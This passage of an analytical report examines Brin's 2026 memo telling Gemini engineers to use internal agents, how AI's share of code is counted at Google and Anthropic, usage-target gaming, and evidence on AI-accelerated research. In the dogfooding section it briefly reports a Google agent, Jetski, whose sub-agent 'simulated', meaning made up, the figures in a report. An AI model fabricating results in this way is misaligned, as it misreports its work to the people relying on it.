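Some of what happened fits the engineer's account. Gemini's test results and rapid user growth led OpenAI to declare an internal emergency in late 2025, so if Google did concentrate on chat, it benefited in some ways. A Google spokesperson also admitted to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and agents, but did not say why it had fallen behind. Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis and a source independent of Google, said that Google's models trailed well behind on coding-agent tests, but his statement is not evidence of the cause.

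Google's shortage of computing power is well documented. Pichai publicly acknowledged it in July 2026. Two months earlier, Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had to wait for computing power while Google also supplied it to Anthropic and Meta. The former employee's complaint about the internal coding tools is consistent with this shortage, but it concerns the computing power needed to run models. The weaker model more likely reflects a shortage of computing power for training.

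There is much less evidence that the shortage hurt coding in particular. That claim comes only from the two anonymous sources who told Cai about disagreements between Gemini's project leaders. Every project wants more chips, so a shortage alone would not explain why coding suffered more than other work. Either somebody at Google decided which projects would go without, or the project leaders argued over the chips. The two sources describe the arguments, and Nolan's engineer describes a preference for search and chat. Both could be right, since project leaders who worked on coding would have struggled to win those arguments while the company cared more about chat. Anthropic was renting some of its chips from Google at the time and still got ahead in coding, which suggests that Google's choices mattered at least as much as its supply.

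## "Primary developers": how much code AI wrote at each company

A developer chooses what to build, writes the code, checks it and is responsible for it when it breaks. A model becomes the "primary developer" by taking over most of this work, but the figures companies publish cover only writing the code.

If an engineer adds gift cards to the online shop using code completion, that is AI-assisted coding, even if the model supplies most of the characters. If an agent adds them, the model has written the code and made dozens of small decisions, such as what happens to the balance on an expired card. The engineer still chose the job, approved the result and will have to explain it if customers lose money. Brin probably had the agent arrangement in mind.

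In *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, Google engineers Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026) had already described how AI might become a primary developer. They expect AI to start as a "pair programmer", then complete individual tasks under supervision, and finally own whole projects. At that last stage, for example, AI would detect a problem in a running product, write the fix and deploy it, involving people only for review. They place Google's code completion at the pair-programmer stage.

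Choosing what to work on may be the last part of the job that AI takes over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a new employee who is told to fix a broken export button, a more experienced one who has to find out why a network slows down, and the most senior employees, who decide what a team should build next quarter. A model could write all the code for the export button without being able to help plan the quarter.

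Anthropic has already automated part of its code review. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it joins the company's main code, while people remain responsible for goals and approvals. It is unclear how closely people check the changes, given that one engineer used Claude to ship more than 800 fixes in a single project in April 2026.

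### The figures quoted around the memo

Reports on the memo compared Google, where AI wrote about 50% of the code, with Anthropic, where it wrote nearly 100%. Wallstreetcn called this difference the "direct trigger" for Google's response, although neither of the memo's two public sentences mentions a share of code.

The Google number came from Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer. On the company's February 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked how Google would find savings to help fund its AI spending. Ashkenazi replied that "about 50% of our codes are written by agents, coding agents", and that Google's engineers then reviewed the code (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, transcript).

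On April 22, two days after Woo's article made the memo public, Pichai told Google's Cloud Next conference that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated" and approved by engineers, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated'*. He said the share had been 50% "last fall", so the figure Ashkenazi gave in February may already have been some months old. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still gave the 75% figure in late October.

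The Anthropic number came from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who wrote on X in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months, including 49 proposed changes in two days. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%.

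Anthropic said that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. In June, according to Fortune (2026), Cherny said that Claude Code was "100% written by Claude Code", but that is one product, made by the team with the most reason to use it.

| Date | Speaker | Share | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, Anthropic | "pretty much 100%" | Code across the company |
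| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70–90% | Code across the company |
| February 2026 | Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet | about 50% | Code from "coding agents", reviewed by engineers |
| April 2026 | Sundar Pichai, Google | 75% | New code, "AI-generated" and approved by engineers |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | more than 80% | Merged code "authored by Claude" |

Using each company's official figure from that spring, the gap between 50% and 100% narrows to one between 75% and somewhat over 80%. The gap may have been small earlier too. In the fall of 2025, when Google's share was 50% by Pichai's account, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of the merged lines at Anthropic, based partly on private conversations with employees there. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recently said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote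 90% of the company's code, then added that this applied to many teams and "not uniformly".

It would be a mistake to conclude that Google had nearly caught up, because the companies may have been counting different things.

### How the method of counting changes the share

Suppose AI agents make 90 changes to the online shop in a month, each 10 lines long. Most of them correct wording or fix small bugs. People make 10 changes of 200 lines each, one of which adds gift cards. The agents have written 900 lines and the people 2,000.

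- Counted by change, AI's share is 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%.
- Counted by line, AI's share is 900 / (900 + 2,000) = 31%.

If the people used code completion for a single line in each of their 10 changes, AI would have helped with every change the shop made. The shop could then report 100% by counting "AI-assisted" changes, although AI's share of the lines would still be 31%.

Anthropic's own wording varies between code "authored by Claude", for its 80% figure, and code written "with Claude Code assistance", which is how its *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* describes the 70–90%. The second wording could include changes that people mostly wrote themselves. The tool Anthropic sells to measure this counts both changes and lines. DeepLearning.AI's article *RSI Is the New AGI* describes the 80% as "authorship or co-authorship" and adds that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,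 gave a similar share for his company in April.

A company also has to decide which code to count. Programmers write many short scripts that they run once and discard, and AI is very good at these. Redwood Research thought that counting all such useful code would have brought AI's share of Anthropic's code in 2025 closer to 90% than to 50%.

The age of the code also affects how much of it AI writes. Cherny told Nolan that his team built Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program, in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. An agent starting a new project can produce thousands of lines in a day, while an engineer working in a codebase as old as Google's may need a day to find the three lines that need to change. AI could therefore do the same proportion of the work at both companies and still write a much smaller share of the lines at the one with older code.

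### How Google has counted

*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) gives Google's formula for measuring AI code completion. It divides the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the number they accepted or typed, leaving out copied and pasted text. By this measure, AI's share was 50% in June 2024.

Tabachnyk and colleagues later counted most pasted text as well, leaving out only very long pastes and whole files. For March 2025, they report AI's share as 70.6% without pastes and 28.7% with them. Of every 1,000 characters that entered the code, about 287 came from AI, 120 from typing and 593 from pasting, so AI's share depends mostly on how Google counts pasted text.

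This makes Google's public figures hard to follow over time. Pichai's figures rise from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), to around 30% in April 2025, 50% that fall and 75% in April 2026. Yet two Google engineers reported 50% in June 2024, and by their formula the share was already above 70% in March 2025. The figure with pastes, 28.7%, is close to the one Pichai gave a month later, so he may have been using that formula. Google has not published the method behind Ashkenazi's 50% or Pichai's 75%.

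The formula would also be a poor fit for those later claims. It was a way to evaluate suggestions that appear while an engineer types, and it counts every accepted character as AI-written, even if the engineer deletes the line a minute later. Ashkenazi, however, spoke of code from agents. If she meant "agents" strictly, they were writing half of Google's code by early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Pichai's remark in April that Google was only then shifting to "truly agentic" work. She may have meant all of Google's AI coding tools.

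### Training models on Google's private code

The strike team's plan to train models on Google's private code could also raise the share of code that AI writes there. If the online shop belonged to Google, a model that hadn't been trained on code for the company's in-house data storage program might write a sensible refund function that could not run.

Google had done this kind of training before the strike team existed. Its engineers use a feature called Transform Code to make small edits by selecting code and describing the change in words. Tabachnyk and colleagues further trained the Gemini models behind it on internal code, so that the training would cover Google's systems.

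The model behind Transform Code was trained on code that Google's engineers had already reviewed and polished, but people usually used the tool halfway through a job, so it "corrected" things that nobody had asked it to change and deleted unfinished work. To address this, volunteers recorded what they would have written whenever they rejected a suggestion. Training on about 400 of these corrections raised the share of suggestions that engineers accepted from 55% to 63%.

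That is a large gain from very little data, which outsiders could not easily have gathered. Google also keeps records of code reviews, failed builds and the repairs that followed, which Chandra and Tabachnyk describe as training material. These records contain the steps between a request and a working result, which an agent needs to learn and public code often leaves out.

Google doesn't release such a model because it could leak trade secrets. Models memorize some of their training data, as Gemini 3 Flash did with a public test problem. A customer who asked the right question might get a piece of Google's search code or learn about a security flaw in it. Google could try to filter the model's answers, but it would have to be confident that no prompt could get around the filter.

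TechRadar and Wallstreetcn both say the work could "theoretically" help engineers build better public models. It could also produce methods that Google can reuse without the private code. For instance, the lesson about unfinished work should apply to programmers anywhere, and Google could collect similar corrections from volunteers working on public projects. Neither benefit is certain, because an agent that is excellent at Google's in-house tools may have learned habits that are useless elsewhere.

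### Better agents or more pressure to use them

AI's share of the code written at Google rose from 50% to 75% in roughly half a year. Better models probably account for some of the increase, since Google released two new Gemini models in that time. Brin's order to use agents can't account for much of it, because Pichai announced the new figure two days after the memo became public. But Google was already pressing staff to use its tools in other ways, including the Jetski leaderboard.

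Pressure to use AI can raise the share of code it writes even if the agents stay the same. Redwood Research notes that staff may use AI as much as possible to learn it or to test the company's product, and that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value. An engineer who has to show more AI use could ask for 50 unnecessary tests, which would all count as AI-generated code.

Google's experiments show that AI's share of code can also rise without a better model. Tabachnyk and colleagues changed how code completion stored and reused recent suggestions, so that they appeared faster and stopped flickering as people typed. This alone increased AI's share of the characters by 41% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 20% to 28%. In a separate test, adding a floating button beside selected code led 64% more people to try Transform Code, again without improving the model.

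An increase in the work engineers finish would be a better sign that agents are useful. Google has some evidence of such an increase for Transform Code. Tabachnyk and colleagues compared about 36,000 developers who began using it in 2024 with 18,000 who did not, and estimated that it increased the number of changes each developer completed by 17.5%. The effect was largest in the first two months. They could not randomly assign people to use the feature, so some developers may have started using it when they had a lot of code to write. The study also did not cover agents, which do much bigger jobs.

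At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But when the company asked 130 of its research staff how much more they were getting done, their median estimate was about four times as much, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain, HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports. The staff estimates may also be too high, since people are poor judges of their own speed.

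Google's rise from 50% to 75% probably came from both better tools and more pressure, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The memo is a reason not to read too much into the share of code written by AI. If AI was already writing at least half of Google's code, Gemini was arguably a primary developer by that measure, yet Brin wrote as though this was still a goal.

The explanation may be which code people still wrote themselves. According to The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*, former employees said some engineers resisted Brin's push because they believed people should still write important code. If those engineers used AI for tests and routine fixes but wrote critical systems such as payments by hand, the 25% of Google's code that people still wrote could include most of the difficult work.

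## "Must be forced": the order to use internal agents

In the sentence quoted by The Verge, Brin wrote that everyone working on Gemini "must be forced to use internal agents" for complicated jobs with many steps. The order covered only the people who build Gemini, and "internal agents" meant Google's own rather than Claude Code or Codex. Engineers could still do small jobs by hand, such as fixing a spelling mistake, but would have to use an agent for longer ones, such as adding gift cards to the online shop.

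In the public text, Brin didn't say who should force engineers to use agents or how a manager would decide that a job was complex enough. It is also unclear what an engineer should do when the agent fails. A manager might ask engineers to start every long job with an agent and let them take over if it gets stuck, or might make them keep trying. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have got stuck often, since it could complete only about half of METR's tasks that take a skilled person about six hours.

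No deadline, penalty or list of exemptions is public, nor is any evidence that Google enforced the order. Brin may have been thinking partly of the Gemini staff who used Claude Code, which Google banned for most employees, according to former employees in the Bloomberg article in The Star.

### Other pressure on Google staff to use AI

News reports mention three other measures alongside the memo, and it is easy to mistake them for parts of Brin's order.

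Google has a leaderboard for Jetski, its internal coding tool, according to two sources cited by Wallstreetcn, which writes that Google copied the idea from Meta. The Decoder reports that the leaderboard ranks teams. Neither outlet explains what it counts, which could be the number of people who use Jetski, how often they use it or how much text it processes for them.

AI training was also compulsory for engineers, but only on some teams outside Google DeepMind, so the requirement did not apply to the Gemini engineers in Brin's order.

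Google also counted AI use in some performance reviews, though the evidence is patchy. A heading in Wallstreetcn's article mentions performance reviews, but the text below it does not. Bloomberg's claim that AI use was a factor comes from one former employee. According to People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*, four employees told *Business Insider* that managers expected non-technical staff to use AI in their daily work, and some had heard that it would affect their reviews later in 2026. Some sales staff had informal weekly quotas. A Google spokesperson said that managers could decide whether to judge people on their use of AI, so the practice probably varied from team to team.

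Google had been pressing employees to use AI for at least ten months when the memo became public. In June 2025, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering, urged software engineers by email to use AI more, according to dev.ua's *Google encourages its engineers to use AI for coding*. Google was also adding AI use to their job descriptions. In July, Pichai told a company meeting that employees had to use AI daily for Google to move forward, Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More* reports. Brin went further by singling out long tasks and using the word "forced".

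### The case for forcing engineers to use a weaker agent

Brin's public sentences give no argument for the order. The likeliest one is the usual case for dogfooding:

1. Engineers who build a model find its faults by using it for their own work.
2. Their use gives the company feedback and training data.
3. Few of them will choose to switch to a tool they think is worse.
4. The company therefore has to require them to use it.

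Amazon had already made part of this argument in November 2025, when two senior vice presidents told staff that Kiro, the company's own coding tool, was now the recommended one. "To make these experiences truly exceptional, we need your help", they wrote, according to The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025).

Using an agent for real work reveals faults that tests miss. 404 Media (2026) describes a Google employee who asked Jetski where the figures in one of its reports had come from. Jetski replied that a second agent working under it had "simulated" them, meaning it had made them up. SWE-bench Pro would not catch this, because it checks only whether code passes its tests. An engineer on Google Maps who found the fault could only report it, but a Gemini engineer might be able to change the model's training. That may be why Brin singled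 out the Gemini team.

Gemini engineers are unusual users, however. They write code for training AI models, with tools that exist only inside Google, and may never run into the problems that annoy a programmer at an online shop. This is a serious weakness if Brin wanted a better product for customers, but it matters much less if he wanted an agent that could help build Gemini.

The argument about training data is also plausible. When an agent does a job, it leaves a trace, a record of every step it took. Orosz reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that an engineer at Meta suspected the company had encouraged heavy AI use partly to collect traces for its next coding model. The engineer was guessing, but Google could use traces in the same way.

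Forced use may produce poor data, though. The corrections that improved Google's Transform Code came from volunteers. An engineer who resents the agent might give it the gift-card job, ignore the result and do the work by hand. Google could still learn something by comparing the agent's attempt with the code the engineer submitted, but it would not know why the engineer rejected the attempt.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that he thinks most people don't change how they work without an incentive. Bloomberg's sources said that some Google engineers were struggling to adopt AI coding at all.

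A week before the memo became public, a reply posted on Google's behalf said that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used "agentic coding" every week, according to Willison (2026). But that figure covers the whole company and includes anyone who gave an agent one small job in a week, so Gemini engineers could still have been doing most of their long jobs without Google's agents.

If Gemini engineers avoided the agents because the agents were bad, Google could have improved the agents first and then let people switch. But an agent that nobody uses for long jobs may stay bad at them. Google needed some users, though not necessarily every Gemini engineer. Volunteers alone would not be ideal, since enthusiasts put up with faults that drive other people away. Google could have included the sceptics by having each engineer use the agents for one week a month. The case for dogfooding supports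 an arrangement like that at least as well as it supports Brin's order.

Amazon is the closest parallel. It kept its engineers off rival coding tools because it wanted to improve its own tool, Kiro, according to Orosz (2026), in a later issue of *The Pulse*. Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* reports that about 1,500 employees used an internal forum to support formally adopting Claude Code, while roughly 70% of Amazon's software engineers were using Kiro. Amazon gave in by May 2026 and allowed both Claude Code and Codex. A spokesperson then said that 83% of Amazon's engineers used Kiro, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*.

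Kiro might have kept its users because the restriction gave Amazon time to improve it, or because people got used to it. Either explanation would be encouraging for Brin. But Kiro runs on Anthropic's Claude models, so Amazon's engineers gave up only a harness they liked. Gemini engineers who moved from Claude Code to Google's agents would have to give up the model too.

Carrying out Brin's order also required computing power. A former employee told Bloomberg that engineers often hit capacity limits on the tools Brin wanted people to use more. Long jobs, with their hundreds of tool calls, would add to the strain. Google could have given Gemini engineers priority, but that would have taken computing power from other uses, perhaps from other teams or from training Gemini. The Jetski leaderboard may have worsened the shortage if it led people elsewhere in Google to use agents for jobs that didn't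 need them.

### Whether AI tools make engineers faster

The biggest risk of the order was that a weak agent would slow down the people trying to improve it. Trials of AI coding tools give some idea of how large that slowdown could be.

The best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that AI made programmers slower. The researchers recruited 16 developers through METR to work on large public projects that the developers had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real jobs, which took about two hours each on average, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude models from that time.

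Developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

If Brin's order slowed Gemini engineers by the same amount, 100 of them would do as much work as 84 did before. Google would have lost the same amount of work by assigning 16 of the 100 to test the agents full-time.

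The developers in the trial were also free to ignore the AI, while engineers under Brin's order would not have been. But the developers chose to use it when it was slowing them down, apparently without noticing. If people judge their own speed that poorly, Gemini engineers could have been wrong to think that Google's agents would slow them down.

AI tools improved a great deal in the following year, and a second trial suggests that they had begun to save time. METR (2026) started the trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both results are uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain.

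METR believes the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some jobs in case the coin toss made them work without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a separate analysis of the data, tried to allow for the missing people and jobs and estimated a gain of 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large gain.

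Some developers ran agents on one job while they worked on another, which made it hard to report how long each job took. This matters for Brin's order because longer agent jobs leave an engineer free for longer. An agent might take three hours to add gift cards but need only 20 minutes of the engineer's time.

Google had run its own trial in the summer of 2024, before its engineers had agents like those in the memo. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same task of adding a logging service to ten files of unfamiliar code. Half had to turn on three AI features, including code completion, and the other half had to turn them off. The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114. After adjusting for differences such as seniority, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, but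 this estimate was not statistically significant.

| Trial | Participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 Google engineers | 21% less | 40% less to 3% more |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
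| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The engineers in Google's trial didn't know the code, while the developers in METR's first trial knew theirs very well. That might explain part of the difference, since AI helps people more when they would otherwise have to look everything up. Gemini engineers working on their own systems are more like METR's developers.

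Writing code faster also doesn't mean finishing more work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but part of the gain never reached the firms' output. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, found the same problem in her own team, and a Google employee told 404 Media that slow testing and human review were now holding up work across the company. Extra review slows down a team in a hurry, but it could help with dogfooding, because reviewers' comments show what the agent did wrong.

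None of these studies can show whether Brin's order was a good idea, because they measure how quickly people work with AI, and the order's main benefit would be a better Gemini. None of them tested Google's 2026 agents or required people to use an in-house agent they thought was worse than a rival's. Google could have tested the order by applying it to a randomly chosen half of the Gemini teams, then comparing the two halves on the work they finished and the faults they found. There is no public sign that it did.

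### Usage targets at other companies

Other companies' attempts to make staff use AI show how an order like Brin's can go wrong. Several of these companies counted tokens, which are pieces of text about four characters long that a model reads and writes.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracked the token use of more than 85,000 staff (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Together they used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some left agents running for hours to climb the ranking. Engineers at Meta told Orosz that the people at the top were producing throwaway work, and one linked some outages to careless AI-generated code. The employee took the leaderboard down in April 2026, within days of The Information's report on it. In June, Meta told staff it would limit their token use because its AI costs had reached billions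 of dollars, The Information reported.

Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI every week. A group of employees built a leaderboard there too, and others gave agents unnecessary jobs to improve their positions, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* (2026). Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the *Financial Times* they thought managers looked at the counts anyway. The company later dropped the leaderboard. Dave Treadwell, one of the executives who had signed the Kiro memo, told employees, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

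People also wasted tokens to avoid looking like laggards. A Microsoft engineer told Orosz that he asked an AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it build features he planned to throw away. Salesforce showed engineers a minimum expected spend, recently $170 a month, and some met it by asking AI for projects unrelated to their work.

These are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target, but they don't prove that every target fails. Shopify had one of the earliest token leaderboards, and Orosz thinks it encouraged developers to try new tools. The company's head of engineering asked the heaviest users what they were doing, which would have made pointless use embarrassing. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defends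 high spending by saying that his best engineer used tokens worth as much as his salary and became five to ten times as productive. But METR's first trial is a good reason to be wary of such estimates, and one exceptional engineer's results are weak evidence of how a target affects everyone else.

The published accounts of the Jetski leaderboard don't mention anyone at Google cheating to climb it. But a Google employee told 404 Media about pressure to exaggerate how long projects would have taken without AI, which would also make the tools seem more useful.

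Brin's order was better than a token target in one respect, because it specified a kind of work rather than an amount of use, so an engineer could not obey it by asking an agent trivial questions. But managers would still need to check who was obeying, and counting tokens would be the easiest way. If they relied on that, Gemini engineers could give an agent a long job, ignore the result and write the code themselves. Managers could prevent this by checking how much the agent had contributed to the finished changes, if they had time to do so for every long job.

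## The "final sprint" and AI that improves itself

Brin wrote that Google had to bridge the gap "to win the final sprint". The phrase suggests a contest that would end soon and that Google could still win. He doesn't explain what the sprint was toward in the two sentences that are public, but in his February 2025 memo he wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot".

### The February 2025 memo

Brin addressed the earlier memo to Gemini researchers at Google DeepMind. The New York Times reported it first, and The Verge's *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'* printed the full text. Brin wrote that Google had "all the ingredients to win this race" but would have to "turbocharge our efforts", and made nine short points about how to do that.

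The best known was about working hours. Brin called about 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity" and complained that people who did the bare minimum demoralized everyone else. He also recommended coming to the office at least every weekday, though Google's official policy remained three days a week, as Fortune noted, citing the Times.

His first point, however, was that "code matters most". He argued that AGI would arrive when AI improved itself, probably "with a lot of human help" at first, so Google's performance at coding was the most important thing. He wanted Google's AI to work on the company's own "1p" (first-party) code, and staff to become the most efficient coders and AI scientists in the world "by using our own AI".

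Brin had therefore already proposed much of what Google did in April 2026. The strike team's work on Google's private code and the use of internal agents both match his request of 14 months earlier. But his tone had changed since 2025, when he wrote that Google had "come a long way" and did not mention being behind. In 2026 he wrote of a gap that Google had to bridge "urgently". He had earlier wanted people to code with AI and had urged staff to use Google's AI. Now he wanted models to be the "primary developers" and wrote that staff "must be forced" to use Google's AI.

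The public part of the 2026 memo doesn't mention 60-hour weeks or the office. It is unclear whether Brin thought the finish was any closer than in 2025. A sprint can be the last stretch of a race, but he had already called the race "final" that year.

### The argument for putting coding first

Brin's reasoning has to be pieced together from the two memos and from reporters' explanations.

| Step | Brin's own words | Reporters' accounts |
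| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding agents speed up AI research | Staff should be the best coders and AI scientists "by using our own AI" (2025) | A coding agent, combined with AI that does mathematics and runs experiments, could automate much of the work (TechRadar, quoting The Information) |
| Faster research produces better agents | AGI will come "when the AI improves itself" (2025) | Better coding is a stepping stone to AI that improves itself (The Decoder) |
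| The advantage compounds | He uses the word "takeoff" (2025), which implies it | "The end goal is AI takeoff" (The Information) |
| A lag in coding becomes a lag in everything | "Code matters most" (2025) comes closest | None |

Suppose Anthropic's researchers can test a new training method in two days because Claude writes the code, while Google's need four. Anthropic can then test twice as many methods, including ones that have nothing to do with coding, and some of them will make the next Claude a better researcher. Google would fall behind in chat and science as well as coding. No quotation shows Brin drawing this last conclusion, but it would explain why he treated a weakness in one kind of product as an emergency.

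In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI does research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. Cai defines it as the point at which the technology can improve "without human intervention", which is stricter than the process Brin described in 2025, with people helping a lot at first. Brin seems to have put Google's resources behind the idea. Cai heard this from only one anonymous source, a person familiar with Brin's efforts, but it is what one would expect from the 2025 memo.

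### How much faster coding can speed up research

The argument depends on how much of AI research is coding. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI research, assumes that much of this work is essentially software engineering. That is plausible for tasks like making a training program run faster, but less so for deciding which experiments are worth running. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. A company could automate some of these tasks almost completely and still need people for the rest.

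Suppose a researcher spends 60% of a five-day week, or three days, coding and the other two days choosing experiments and interpreting the results. An agent that doubles coding speed cuts the three days to one and a half. The week's work then takes three and a half days, so research is about 1.43 times as fast (5 / 3.5).

Even if coding took no time, the other two days would remain, so research could be at most 5 / 2 = 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

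The same sum shows what happens if each generation of agents doubles the speed of coding again. Suppose that developing a new generation used to take 12 months, and that this time shrinks in line with the researcher's week:

| Speed of coding | Days for a week's work | Speed of research | Months to develop the next generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 5 | 1× | 12 |
| 2× | 3.5 | 1.43× | 8.4 |
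| 4× | 2.75 | 1.82× | 6.6 |
| 8× | 2.4 | 2.11× | 5.7 |
| No limit | 2 | 2.5× | 4.8 |

The first doubling saves 3.6 months, the second 1.8 and the third 0.9. Progress gets faster, but for it to take off, AI would also have to speed up the other two days of work. If coding were ten times as fast and everything else twice as fast, the week's work would take 1.3 days and research would be 3.8 times as fast.

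The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes little effort to write, they might test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. The calculation also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes it too optimistic. An agent can write the code for a hundred training runs in an afternoon, but Google still needs chips to run them, and it was short of chips in 2026.

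### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, the company Brin was trying to catch. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took eleven weeks, with access to some of Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about fifteen employees and examined test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

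METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at "well-specified" tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. These tasks have clear goals and answers that are easy to check. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many tests into one score.

| Estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
| --- | --- |
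| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same data under other reasonable methods | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4× |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

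Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case. Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

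The estimate was still higher than some informed people had expected. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report was less definite, and METR calculated from figures in it that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

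A doubling of overall progress would mean that researchers themselves had sped up by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, sets out the reasoning step by step:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to make up the whole difference. For instance, if each used to supply half of the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
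2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power stays the same, researchers have to work nine times as fast to find methods three times as fast, because 3 × 3 = 9.
3. The easiest ideas go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a speed-up of about four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty in the first two steps, then raises the estimate to roughly ten for the third. She stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times in their own work, but METR's first trial of AI coding tools showed how badly people can misjudge this.

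A tenfold speed-up would mean doing the week's five days of work in half a day. Faster coding alone could not achieve that, because choosing experiments and interpreting results would still take two days. If Cotra is roughly right, either AI is helping with those parts too, or coding was taking up more than 90% of researchers' time.

There is some evidence that AI can help with the other parts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight research problems. The same separate agent wrote the code for every model, so the models' own coding skill did not affect the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got as far as the best human expert with less than half the computing power for experiments (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37). The problems were given in advance, so the test did not cover choosing what to study, which is arguably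 the hardest part.

### Another explanation for the speed-up

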